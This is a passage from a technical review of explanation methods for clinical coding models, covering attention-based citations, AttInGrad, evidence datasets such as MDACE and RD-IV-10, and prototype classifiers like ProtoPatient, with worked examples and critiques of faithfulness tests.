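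For the model, they used adversarially robust training, which teaches a network to give stable predictions when its input changes slightly. They hoped that this would stop the model from relying on irrelevant words. They tried three versions:

- Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the usual training loss $L$, so that the model minimises $L + \lambda \lVert \nabla_X L \rVert_2$. The second term is large when a small change to the input vectors $X$ would change the loss a lot.
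- Projected gradient descent searches for the small change to the input vectors that does the most damage, then trains the model to predict the right codes despite it.
- Token masking looks for a mask that hides as much of the note as possible without changing the prediction, usually about 90% of it. The model then learns to give the same prediction from what is left.

For picking out the words, they proposed AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight by a second measure called input-times-gradient:

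$$s_{\ell,n} = \alpha_{\ell,n} \left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial \hat{y}_\ell}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_n$ is the vector for token $n$ before the encoder mixes in any context, and the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each number in that vector. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the vector and the gradient entry by entry, and the double bars give the length of the result. Attention shows which positions the last layer used, while input-times-gradient traces the effect back to the original words. Suppose the encoder has stored the fact about warfarin in a nearby full stop. The full stop might have an attention weight of 0.50 but an input-times-gradient of only 0.02, so their product is 0.01. If "warfarin" has values of 0.20 and 0.30, its product is 0.06, and the system cites the drug.

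Edin and colleagues trained a modified PLM-ICD ten times with each training method and tested it on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE. The table gives the averages. F1 measures plausibility and the other columns measure faithfulness.

| Training | Method | F1 (%) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
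| Standard | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Human evidence | Attention | 42.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Human evidence | AttInGrad | 43.0 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Gradient regularisation | Attention | 37.7 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Gradient regularisation | AttInGrad | 41.2 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Token masking | Attention | 37.0 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Projected gradient descent | Attention | 35.4 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
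| Projected gradient descent | AttInGrad | 39.3 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

In the paper's main comparison, AttInGrad with token masking (41.9%) nearly tied with attention trained on human evidence (42.2%). Almost all of the improvement came from AttInGrad, which already reached 41.5% on the standard model. Token masking added 0.4 points, while results varied by about three points between training runs. On a larger test set of 242 summaries, token masking and gradient regularisation each added 0.7 points. Robust training did not make the predicted codes less accurate.

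AttInGrad also produced fewer empty explanations, which occur when no token passes the threshold for inclusion. With attention on the standard model, 21.1% of explanations were empty, compared with 3.0% for AttInGrad. Beckh and colleagues point out that Edin and colleagues used annotated spans to set the threshold, which qualifies the claim that the method needs no human evidence.

AttInGrad is more faithful than attention on both measures for the standard model. Input-times-gradient has better sufficiency (0.17) but worse comprehensiveness (0.75), so no method wins on both. Edin and colleagues also report that attention trained on human evidence had about twice the sufficiency score of their own method, AttInGrad (0.42 against 0.18). This compares two different models, and their own warning about AOPC seems to apply, since their measures are also averages along a masking curve. Input-times-gradient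 also had worse sufficiency on the model trained with human evidence (0.26 against 0.17 on the standard model), so that model may just need more of the note to reach its score. Gradient regularisation did slightly better than token masking without training the model on masked notes, even though token masking may have an unfair advantage because it trains the model on notes much like those in the test.

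Training on human evidence improved the plausibility of attention by almost six points but that of input-times-gradient by only 0.4. If the model had learned to rely on better words, both should have improved noticeably. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that this training mainly corrects where the attention falls and barely changes which words the model relies on. A hospital that paid for annotations might get more plausible highlights from a classifier that works the same way as before.

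### Attention on punctuation

Attention results varied between training runs about three times as much as those for the gradient methods. Edin and colleagues traced much of this variation to tokens without any letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks. These make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% of those in the coders' evidence. Runs in which they made up a large share of the five highest-weighted tokens had lower plausibility and comprehensiveness.

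Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores medical information in punctuation tokens, as Wu and colleagues found with stop words, and that nothing in training controls which tokens it uses. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of punctuation tokens to zero, F1 rose from 36.5% to 40.2% for attention and from 41.5% to 42.4% for AttInGrad. Ignoring punctuation, which takes almost no computation, therefore gives attention most of AttInGrad's advantage in plausibility.

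LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, hide many different sets of words and measure how the score changes. Each took about 45 minutes per note on a powerful graphics processor, so both were tested on only one trained model. On that model, LIME reached an F1 of 36.1%, below both attention and AttInGrad.

These results come from one hospital, one model design and a small test set. The explanations were also worse where the model was wrong. For the standard model with AttInGrad, F1 was 43.9% for codes the model found and 35.7% for codes it missed. Edin and colleagues do not think researchers should try to close this gap by making explanations more plausible, because a plausible explanation of a mistake would misrepresent how the model reached it.

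### How close the citations come

A coder cannot tell from an F1 of 42% what to expect from a citation. Beckh and colleagues took two of the models, one trained with human evidence and one with gradient regularisation, and sorted their AttInGrad citations by how closely they matched the coders' evidence in 586 test cases. An exact match contains the same tokens as the evidence. A proximate match touches every span the coder marked, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of the evidence. A partial match overlaps the evidence but fails one of those conditions.

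The model trained on human evidence cited at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. This standard is generous because a token may be only a fragment of a word, like the "pirin" in "aspirin". Exact matches were much rarer, and the two models agreed on only 49 of them, mostly well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis". A citation close to the correct passage may be good enough for a coder who only needs to find the right part of a long note.

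Many of the complete misses were not really wrong either. Two of the researchers compared the cited words with the coder's words in every complete miss. They judged the two equivalent in meaning in 46% of misses for the model trained on human evidence and 53% for the other model. In many of these cases, the model had probably found another mention of the same condition. These figures are rough because both researchers had only basic medical knowledge and did not look at the context.

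A model cited "ACE" (a class of blood-pressure drugs) and the word "hypertension" for hypertension, and the antiviral drug acyclovir for shingles. These words may well have raised the score, which would make the citations faithful. But Beckh and colleagues doubt that a drug should count as evidence, since doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions, and a treatment that began after diagnosis cannot explain the diagnosis.

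They also found that the models were more likely to miss a code when they cited fewer words for it, while the length of the coder's own evidence made little difference. This surprised them, because a short, specific citation looks like a sign of confidence. Part of the reason may be that a score close to zero usually has a tiny gradient, so few tokens pass a fixed threshold. Where the model trained on human evidence cited nothing, its average score was 0.002. A coder still shouldn't take a one-word citation as a sign that the model is confident.

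More than a third of the 586 cases are codes that the models failed to predict, but the cases leave out codes that the models predicted wrongly, because MDACE has no evidence for those. Edin and colleagues' plausibility scores also leave them out, so neither study shows what a citation for a wrong code looks like. This is a serious gap, because a coder who reviews suggestions has to catch the wrong codes and never sees the missed ones.

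### RD-IV-10, a newer dataset

Li and colleagues object to MDACE on other grounds. Its coders worked from scratch, so their codes overlap with the original MIMIC-III codes by only 37% per document. PLM-ICD's precision among its top eight codes falls from 78% to 55% when MDACE's codes replace the originals. Most codes also have only one marked passage, and ICD-9 is obsolete.

RD-IV-10, an alternative to MDACE, has 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 codes. Annotators received the codes the hospital had assigned and looked for every passage that supported them, including indirect evidence such as medication. They marked 36 passages per document, averaging 5.4 tokens each, compared with 14 passages averaging 2.1 tokens in MDACE.

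The annotators found no support for some codes, and the code for former smokers appears repeatedly among these. Li and colleagues mostly blame mistakes by the original coders. But the annotators saw only the discharge summary, and in MDACE about an eighth of the inpatient evidence was in other documents, so some of those codes may have been correct.

RD-IV-10 is richer than MDACE but not clearly more reliable. One annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine marked all 150 documents, and a second with a master's degree checked some of the codes in 13. Their agreement, measured by F1, was 53% for tokens and 32% for whole passages. Some published examples are questionable. For example, the passages marked for long-term anticoagulant use include aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs and belong under different codes.

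Li and colleagues used the dataset to compare three sources of explanations. The simplest was an existing set of links from phrases to medical concepts, such as from "T2DM" to type 2 diabetes. For the second, they gave large language models a note and a code and asked for the supporting passages. The third was the attention weights of CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, from which they took the top 200 tokens for each code. Gemini 2-Flash did best, with a token F1 of 30.1%, and a version of Llama 3.3 that the researchers ran on their own hardware reached 27.8%. The linked phrases scored 6.3%, and the attention weights between 3.1% and 5.0%.

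Li and colleagues conclude that the attention-based citations do not align with human explanations, but their cut-off of 200 tokens per code exaggerates the failure. On the documents in this comparison, PLM-ICD cited 173,633 tokens where the annotators had marked 12,517. Even if the cited tokens had included all 12,517, its F1 would have been only about 13%. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's F1 rose from 2.8% to 9.5% when they took 50 tokens instead of 200. Edin and colleagues, who tuned their threshold, got an F1 of 36.6% from attention on MDACE. Attention still did badly on recall, which a larger cut-off should raise, since 200 tokens per code captured only 32% of what the annotators had marked.

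Gemini's result concerns only plausibility. Gemini received the code and searched for text to support it, without access to the classifier that might have assigned it. It would presumably have searched the same way if that classifier had relied on "No fever". Li and colleagues ran masking tests only on the attention-based citations, so their comparison shows that a language model can find good supporting passages, but not that it can explain another model's decision.

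They then used Gemini's passages as training data. Adding them as a second objective for PLM-ICD's attention left its coding performance almost unchanged and raised plausibility by about one point. A different design raised plausibility much more. It treats each supporting passage as a named entity whose type is the ICD code, so the model learns to mark passages and assign codes in one step. After training on 5,000 notes, its F1 for whole passages was 26.5%, compared with 18.2% for Gemini and 4.1% for PLM-ICD. It was worse at coding, with a macro-F1 of 53.5% against PLM-ICD's 61.1%. In such a model, the citation is at least part of how the code is assigned, which is not true of a passage that Gemini finds afterwards.

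## Classifiers that compare a patient with prototypes

A prototype classifier can select words with label-wise attention, as CAML does, but it scores each label by the distance from the label's summary vector to a prototype vector, a learned point that represents a typical case of that label. Doctors can't interpret a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, so the system shows them the prototypical patient, the training record closest to that point.

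### Class means and parts of pictures

Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced prototypical networks in 2017 for few-shot learning, where a model has to recognise a class from a handful of examples. Their network encodes each example as a vector and averages the vectors in each class to get that class's prototype. It then assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. For example, if the notes of three patients with intracerebral haemorrhage have the vectors (1.4, 0), (1.6, 0.8) and (1.5, 0.7), the prototype for that class is (1.5, 0.5). Three notes are enough to compute it, which makes the method attractive for rare ICD codes.

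Chen, Li and colleagues built ProtoPNet in 2019 as an image classifier whose reasons people could inspect. Rudin, one of its creators, cites this bird-recognition network in her argument against post-hoc explanations. ProtoPNet encodes each patch of a picture as a vector and has several prototypical parts for each species. It compares each prototype with every patch, keeps only the highest similarity for that prototype, and then adds up the weighted similarities.

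A prototype that training has moved around freely may not correspond to anything in a real picture. ProtoPNet therefore replaces each prototype $p$ with the nearest vector from a real training example of the same class:

$$p \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z} \lVert z - p \rVert$$

Here $Z$ contains the vectors of the training examples for that class. After this projection, the prototype used in the calculation has the same vector as the example shown on the screen. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) repeats the projection periodically while training a classifier for magnified images of skin. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends that clinical prototypes correspond to real patients, so that a system can display a patient's medical record.

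### From an admission note to a distance

ProtoPatient applies these ideas to diagnosis prediction. van Aken and colleagues could not simply encode each note as one vector, because their patients have 11 diagnoses on average. A single vector tends to land somewhere between the prototypes of all these diagnoses, which blurs the signs of any one of them, especially a rare one. They therefore gave each diagnosis its own view of the note:

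1. PubMedBERT, a transformer pretrained on biomedical articles, reads up to 512 tokens of the admission note and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each.
2. A linear layer compresses each token vector to 256 numbers.
3. For each diagnosis $\ell$, label-wise attention weights the tokens, using the same formula as CAML, and adds them up into a summary vector $v_\ell$.
4. The model computes the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from $v_\ell$ to the prototype vector $p_\ell$ and converts it into a score.

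The last step is

$$d_\ell = \lVert v_\ell - p_\ell \rVert_2, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(-d_\ell)$$

The invented note had the summary vector (1.45, 0.31) for intracerebral haemorrhage. If the prototype is the mean from above, (1.5, 0.5), the distance is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.19^2}$, or about 0.20, and the score is about 0.45.

In an ordinary scoring layer, more of a strong sign always raises the score, but in a prototype layer it can lower the score by moving the note's vector past the prototype. Suppose the note had contained only "Struck by car", with the vector (2, 0). The earlier scoring vector $\beta = (1, 1)$ and offset of 0.25 would have raised the score slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90. The prototype classifier would have lowered it from 0.45 to 0.33, because (2, 0) is 0.71 away from the prototype.

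During training, the model adjusts the encoder, the attention vectors and the prototypes together to minimise the binary cross-entropy, summed over all patients and diagnoses:

$$L = -\sum \big[\, y \ln \hat{y} + (1-y) \ln(1-\hat{y}) \,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the hospital recorded the diagnosis and 0 if it didn't. The effect is to pull a diagnosis's prototype and the patients who have it towards each other, and to push everyone else away.

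### A score that stops at one half

The score $\sigma(-d)$ can't exceed 0.5, because the distance $d$ can't be negative. A patient who matches the prototype exactly scores 0.5, so a score of 0.45 is close to the maximum.

The ceiling comes from adapting a single-label method to a task with many labels. If exactly one class is correct, a prototypical network can apply softmax to the negative distances, so each class's probability also depends on how far away the other classes are. With two classes at distances of 0.2 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.94. A patient can have several diagnoses at once, so ProtoPatient scores each separately with $\sigma$, and greater distances to the other diagnoses don't raise the probability of a good match towards 1.

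The software does not seem to include an offset that the paper's formula leaves out. In the copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the negative distance goes straight into $\sigma$ unless the user switches on an optional extra layer. The code calculates F1 with a threshold of 0.269, which is $\sigma(-1)$, so the model assigns a diagnosis if the note lies within a distance of about 1 from the prototype.

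The ceiling does not change how the model ranks patients for a diagnosis, so it does not lower AUROC. But the score is not a probability. If a note lists diabetes among the patient's chronic conditions, the hospital will very probably record it again, yet the model can't give it a score above 0.5. The training loss for that patient also never drops below 0.69, however well the note matches. Anyone who shows these scores to a doctor should rescale them or at least explain the scale.

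### Where training starts

van Aken and colleagues start each prototype at the class mean, as Snell and colleagues did, and then let training move it. They reason that some patients represent a diagnosis better than others, while a mean counts them all equally. Starting from the means halved the number of training steps compared with starting from random points.

Attention vectors that start at random have a similar problem, because the first summary vectors may contain little about the diagnosis. One version of ProtoPatient starts each diagnosis's attention vector as the average of the token vectors of informative words. It picks these words using TF-IDF, which is high when a word is frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. A threshold of 0.05 gave five to ten words per diagnosis.

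The encoder already represents medical language fairly well, so it needs only small adjustments. The prototypes and attention vectors need to change much more, so the researchers update them in much larger steps.

### What the doctor sees

ProtoPatient highlights the words with the highest attention weights in a new patient's note and in the note of a prototypical earlier patient. In one published example, a bicycle struck a 35-year-old man from behind and he lost consciousness for six minutes. The display shows "struck by a bicycle" beside "struck by vehicle" from the earlier patient's note, and "coma score 9" beside "with a gcs of 10" (the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness).

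The model averages each note's weighted tokens into one vector and computes a single distance from that vector to the prototype. Unlike ProtoPNet, which matches a prototype with an image patch, it does not compare "struck by a bicycle" with "struck by vehicle", although the pairing suggests that it does.

The model also has no projection step. The score depends on the learned prototype vector, while the doctor sees the patient nearest to it. In the code example in *ProtoPatient Model for Multi-Label Classification*, the documentation on Hugging Face, the search starts from the prototype and not from the new patient, so everyone with the same predicted diagnosis gets the same prototypical patient. Of the three haemorrhage patients above, the system would show the one at (1.5, 0.7), which is closest to the prototype. The invented note is closer to the patient at (1.4, 0), at a distance of 0.31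 compared with 0.39.

Van Aken and colleagues also suggest showing the patients furthest from the prototype as examples of atypical cases, and using the spread of distances to indicate how much a diagnosis varies.

Some details of the display come from the software rather than the model's design. The helper functions that a Hugging Face user, row56, uploaded with the model block attention to section headings such as "chief complaint:" and to the markers at the start and end of the text, but not to punctuation or stop words. To colour a word, they multiply its attention weight by eight and cap the result at 1, so every word with a weight of 0.125 or more gets the full colour. In the invented note, "Struck by car" (0.61) and "Unconscious for six minutes" (0.22) would look equally important, and "No fever" (0.08) would be about two-thirds as bright.

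### Accuracy on 1,266 diagnoses

van Aken and colleagues tested ProtoPatient on the MIMIC-III admission notes and averaged the results of three training runs. They report macro AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which is low when a model buries the few true cases of a diagnosis among false alarms. In the table, "ordinary" means a standard scoring layer on top of PubMedBERT.

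| Scoring layer | Dimensions | Macro AUROC (%) | Macro PR AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 768 | 83.48 | 13.42 |
| Ordinary, label-wise attention | 768 | 84.10 | 19.74 |
| ProtoPatient | 768 | 83.56 | 14.36 |
| Ordinary | 256 | 83.61 | 13.35 |
| Ordinary, label-wise attention | 256 | 84.68 | 17.15 |
| ProtoPatient | 256 | 86.93 | 21.16 |
| ProtoPatient, informed attention start | 256 | 87.93 | 17.92 |

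ProtoPatient reached an AUROC of 86.93, compared with 83.48 for plain PubMedBERT. An older type of network, with hierarchical attention, reached 83.38, and three transformers pretrained on hospital notes did worse than PubMedBERT. Starting the attention vectors from informative words raised ProtoPatient's AUROC by another point but lowered its PR AUC by more than three points, so it isn't a clear improvement.

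The other results in the table make it less clear that the prototypes caused the improvement. Plain PubMedBERT has no label-wise attention, so it isn't the right baseline for judging the prototypes alone. At 768 dimensions, the prototype layer is half a point behind an ordinary layer with label-wise attention on AUROC and more than five points behind on PR AUC. It leads only after compression to 256 dimensions, by about two points on AUROC and four on PR AUC. The best version of ProtoPatient has a PR AUC of 21.16, compared with 19.74 for the best version of the ordinary layer, whose score has a standard deviation of 1.27 across runs.

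Prototypes without label-wise attention did badly, with an AUROC of 81.89 and a PR AUC of 9.94. One would expect this if a single vector per note blurs the diagnoses together.

van Aken and colleagues attribute the benefit of compression to having fewer numbers to learn. With 1,266 diagnoses, the attention and prototype vectors contain about 1.9 million numbers at 768 dimensions and 650,000 at 256. The ordinary layer has similarly many, though, and compression helped its AUROC much less. Part of the reason may be that a distance counts a difference in any dimension equally, relevant or not. An ordinary layer can learn a weight near zero for a dimension that has nothing to do with the diagnosis. A prototype layer can't, so it has more to gain when the encoder discards such dimensions.

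### Rare diagnoses and another set of records

ProtoPatient's largest gains over the other models were on diagnoses with about 50 or fewer training examples. For diagnoses with fewer than ten, initializing the attention vectors with informative words helped a lot, presumably because that is too few examples to train a randomly initialized vector to focus on the right words.

Research on image recognition suggests why distances to prototypes might suit rare classes. In *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Sharma, Xian and colleagues point out that in ordinary softmax classifiers, classes with more training data tend to have longer weight vectors. Longer vectors produce larger scores, which favours common classes. The paper uses distances to prototypes as scores to avoid this bias. The argument applies only loosely to ICD coding, where models don't usually score labels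 with softmax. Rare diagnoses also have few positive cases in the test set, so their AUROC values are noisy.

To simulate a move to another clinic, van Aken and colleagues ran the trained models without further training on 1,118 admission notes from i2b2, a separate public dataset. ProtoPatient reached a macro AUROC of 87.38, compared with 82.11 for PubMedBERT. Here the prototype layer did better even at 768 dimensions, scoring 85.28. The ordinary layer with label-wise attention at 256 dimensions averaged 79.78 but varied by more than five points between runs. These results are better evidence for prototypes than those from MIMIC-III. But the i2b2 notes have only five labels, all for common conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, so they can't be used to test whether the gains on rare diagnoses also transfer.

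Some of ProtoPatient's accuracy probably comes from notes that already name the diagnosis. For intracerebral haemorrhage, the 15 words with the highest attention weights include "hemorrhage", "bleed", "stroke" and "ICH", the abbreviation for the condition. The doctors classified ten of the 15 as describing the condition and four as symptoms.

These results date from 2022, and the models compared are all far smaller than current large language models. Later scores are hard to compare with them because the task has changed. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on ProtoPatient, predict only the main diagnosis and remove notes that mention it directly. One of their datasets has 1,054 ICD-10 codes from MIMIC-IV, and the 163 most common cover 80% of the patients.

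They also use conformal prediction, because a model's raw scores are not probabilities. This method turns the scores into a set of diagnoses that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Calibrating it for each diagnosis requires enough examples of that diagnosis, so they pool diagnoses that have too few examples with related ones. In their illustration, rheumatic chorea (a movement disorder that follows rheumatic fever) has only three patients, so they pool it with two other rheumatic conditions.

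### More than one typical patient

ProtoPatient has one prototype per diagnosis, although most diseases can present in several ways. Suppose some patients with intracerebral haemorrhage arrive after an accident, like the one in the invented note, and others arrive with a sudden headache and no injury. Suppose also that the headache patients have summary vectors near (0.1, 1.8). A single prototype halfway between the groups, say at (0.75, 1.25), gives the invented note a score of 0.24 and a headache patient 0.30. The training record nearest that prototype may not resemble either group. With separate prototypes at (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), both patients score about 0.45.

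Two doctors who reviewed ProtoPatient's output found some prototypical patients unhelpful, including some who differed strongly from the patient being classified. Van Aken and colleagues recommend multiple prototypes per diagnosis as the next step, and the code on Hugging Face already supports them. It uses the distance to the nearest prototype for each diagnosis and can penalize prototypes of the same diagnosis that lie close together.

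Figueroa, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Boosting Long-Tail Data Classification with Sparse Prototypical Networks*. The model's documentation, published by the research group DATEXIS, lists five prototypes per label, 256 dimensions and the same limit of 512 tokens. The labels are now ICD-10 codes, each with its own score threshold. For some extremely rare diseases, the data used to set the thresholds contained no positive case, and the stored threshold is zero. Since every score is above zero, the model would assign the disease to every patient. DATEXIS recommends using 0.20 in those cases, which prevents this but is not specific to the disease. Extra prototypes can't make up for the lack of patients with these diseases in the data.

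van Aken and colleagues also point out that clinicians could change the model after training, either by adding a prototype for a new condition or by choosing a patient they consider typical. This would be a real advantage over an ordinary scoring layer, whose weights mean nothing to a doctor. A new condition would also need an attention vector, however, and a doctor can't supply one just by picking a patient. The method of starting from informative words might provide it.

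Another limitation is that ProtoPatient scores each diagnosis separately, without representing which diagnoses often occur together or rule each other out.

### Prototypes for whole texts

Outside medicine, most prototype classifiers for text compare the whole input with whole training examples. ProSeNet, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an early example. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, applied the approach to detecting propaganda in single sentences from news articles. Their model has 20 prototypes and measures the squared distance $d_j$ from the sentence to each of them. A linear layer then computes the score for each class $k$:

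$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, d_j$$

The layer has no offset, so all the information has to pass through the prototypes. One extra term in the training loss draws each prototype towards at least one training sentence, and another draws each training sentence towards at least one prototype. The system explains a decision by showing the training sentences nearest to the prototypes that influenced it most.

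Das and colleagues use one of their 20 prototypes to represent sentences without propaganda. They argue that these sentences need a separate "background" prototype because they have nothing in common except the absence of propaganda. Clinical labels have the same asymmetry, because patients without a haemorrhage don't resemble each other. ProtoPatient has no background prototype and treats distance from a diagnosis's prototype as enough evidence that the patient doesn't have that diagnosis.

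Prototypes can also collapse onto the same few examples. Das and colleagues listed the five nearest training sentences for each of their 20 prototypes and found only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100. After they normalised the distances, the number rose to 88 and macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.75, the same score as the underlying language model without prototypes. A clinical model with five prototypes per diagnosis could fail in the same way and show a doctor nearly the same record five times.

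They also tested whether the examples help non-experts. Without help, participants correctly judged whether a sentence contained propaganda 59% of the time. With the model's prediction and the similar examples, they were correct on 84% of the sentences the model got right, but only 26% of those it got wrong. The examples seem to have made wrong predictions persuasive. The participants were crowd workers judging news, and doctors may be harder to mislead about medicine.

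Other designs differ in what they use as a prototype. Proto-Trex ties each prototype to a real piece of training text, which applies ProtoPNet's projection idea to language. *Proto-lm* (2023) puts a prototype layer on top of a pretrained language model and uses attention to highlight words in the input. In its example, the model classifies a review by relating it to prototypes for very positive reviews. This design is the closest to ProtoPatient, but its attention isn't specific to each label. A clinical classifier can't simply adopt a design made for single-label text, such as reviews with one sentiment each, because a patient with 11 diagnoses needs a separate view of the text for each diagnosis.

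### Clinical prototypes in 2025 and 2026

Recent clinical prototype models mostly work with data other than notes. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and Statchen, 2025) classifies electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, using 71 diagnostic labels. It assigns several labels at once, as ProtoPatient does, but unlike ProtoPatient it projects its prototypes onto real training examples. Clinicians who reviewed the projected prototypes rated them as representative and clear.

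*An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) presents MEDIC, a model for tables of patient measurements. MEDIC first sorts each measurement into ranges, such as abnormally high glucose. It then groups a few features that a doctor might consider together, such as fever and raised CRP (a marker of inflammation), and compares the patient with prototypes based on real cases. Every step uses quantities that a doctor already understands. A model that reads notes doesn't start with such quantities, because its prototypes lie in a space that its encoder constructed.

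The dermoscopy model learns one set of prototypes for signs of disease and another for artefacts in the images, and bases the diagnosis on the first set. A similar model for clinical notes might separate "Unconscious for six minutes" from a phrase that only reflects how one trauma team writes. Deciding which is which would be difficult, because "No fever" is an artefact for one diagnosis and real evidence for another.

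## Whether prototype explanations match the model's computation

ProtoPatient shows doctors explanations of the form "this patient probably has the diagnosis, because these words make him resemble that earlier patient". To produce the score, label-wise attention turns the words into a summary vector, and the distance from that vector to the prototype vector determines the score. The display then shows a real patient in place of the prototype vector. An explanation can be accurate about one of these steps and inaccurate about the next, so each step needs its own check.

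### From distance to score

In ProtoPatient, the distance $d$ between a note and a prototype fully determines the score, $\sigma(-d)$, so every note at a distance of 0.20 from the haemorrhage prototype scores 0.45.

Prototype classifiers for whole texts usually combine several prototypes in a linear layer, which makes it harder to describe how the prototypes lead to a prediction. Das and colleagues call the explanations of their propaganda detector "faithful by design" because this layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. That is true of the layer, but the explanations rank prototypes by how close they are to the input, which is different from how much they contribute. The score for a class is a sum of distances, each multiplied by a learned weight. With raw distances, a prototype that matched the input perfectly would contribute zero, and the whole score would come from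 the others. The final model normalises the distances, which lets near prototypes contribute too, but the learned weights can still make the ranking by contribution differ from the ranking by closeness.

A more direct check is to remove a prototype and see how accuracy changes. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) did this in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*. Their Proto-Trex model used ten prototypes to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they removed the top prototype, the one the system would give as its main reason. Accuracy fell from 80.05% to 69.66% with the SBERT encoder, and from 84.57% to 49.91%, about chance level, with GPT-2. These drops show that the predictions depend on the prototypes.

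Some fall was inevitable, though, because removing the largest term in favour of a class always lowers that class's score. The test needs a comparison with prototypes that should not matter, and *Proto-lm* includes one. It reports how the model's confidence changes, averaged over four language tasks, when the final-layer weights of some prototypes are set to zero. Removing the prototypes most similar to the input lowered confidence further as the share removed rose from 1% to 50%. Confidence changed relatively little when the least similar prototypes were removed, but a lot when only those were kept.

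Both experiments remove a vector, which the user never sees. If a programming error made the system display random, unrelated text next to each prototype, the test results would not change. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the prototypes take part in the computation, but they provide no evidence that the displayed examples represent those prototypes.

Friedrich and colleagues also ran a masking test on the input. For SBERT, comprehensiveness was 0.22 and sufficiency was −0.08, and they conclude that the classifier is generally faithful. However, they masked the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for each label, rather than words the model had cited. The result shows that the model relies on much the same words as people do, but the test does not evaluate any explanation the model gave.

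*Proto-lm* also reports how often crowd workers could identify the model's decision from its explanation. On sentences from film reviews, they succeeded 90% of the time with the five most similar prototypes, 87.3% with LIME, and 42.3% with random prototypes, which is worse than guessing between two labels. The workers seem to have inferred the decision from the sentiment of the prototypes, answering "positive" if all the prototypes shown were positive reviews. This works well when the model picks prototypes of the class it predicts, even if they explain nothing about how the model processed the sentence.

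### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction

When a classifier adds up evidence from hundreds of prototypes and displays ten, the prototypes it leaves out could have changed the outcome. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) worked out how many prototypes an explanation must include to guarantee the prediction. Their experiments used ProtoPNet, the image classifier whose design ProtoPatient adapts.

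Their illustration has two penguin species and five prototypes. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any part of the picture, and each class has a weight for each prototype.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
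| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the model predicts a royal penguin. If the display shows only the top prototype, the reader learns only that the royal beak has an activation of 8 and that no other activation is higher. But a picture with activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 also fits that description, and it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model would predict an emperor penguin with the same explanation.

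Adding the neck patch to the explanation fixes this. The user now knows that the royal beak has 8, the neck patch has 3, and the remaining three prototypes have at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the black back have 3 each and the royal crests have 0. Emperor then scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and royal scores 15 + 80 = 95. Royal still scores higher, so these two prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction. Soria and colleagues call such a set of facts about the model's internal vectors an abductive latent explanation. Their simplest algorithm finds one by adding the next most active prototype until the worst case no longer changes the prediction.

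Real image classifiers need far more than two prototypes. The table gives the average number for some of their datasets, on models that started with ten prototypes per class.

| Images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Pet breeds (Oxford Pet) | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 193.6 | 525.5 |
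| Bird species (CUB200) | 217.0 | 352.0 |

They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't fully support this, since correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average and many could have needed fewer than ten. The guarantee is also very demanding, because the worst case may combine activations that no actual photograph would produce. Still, birds needed 217 on average, so ten prototypes almost certainly cannot account for a typical bird prediction.

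The sharp increase in explanation size for wrong predictions may be more useful in practice. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a large explanation as a sign that the model is uncertain. Coders have to catch wrong codes, so such a warning would be worth testing on clinical text.

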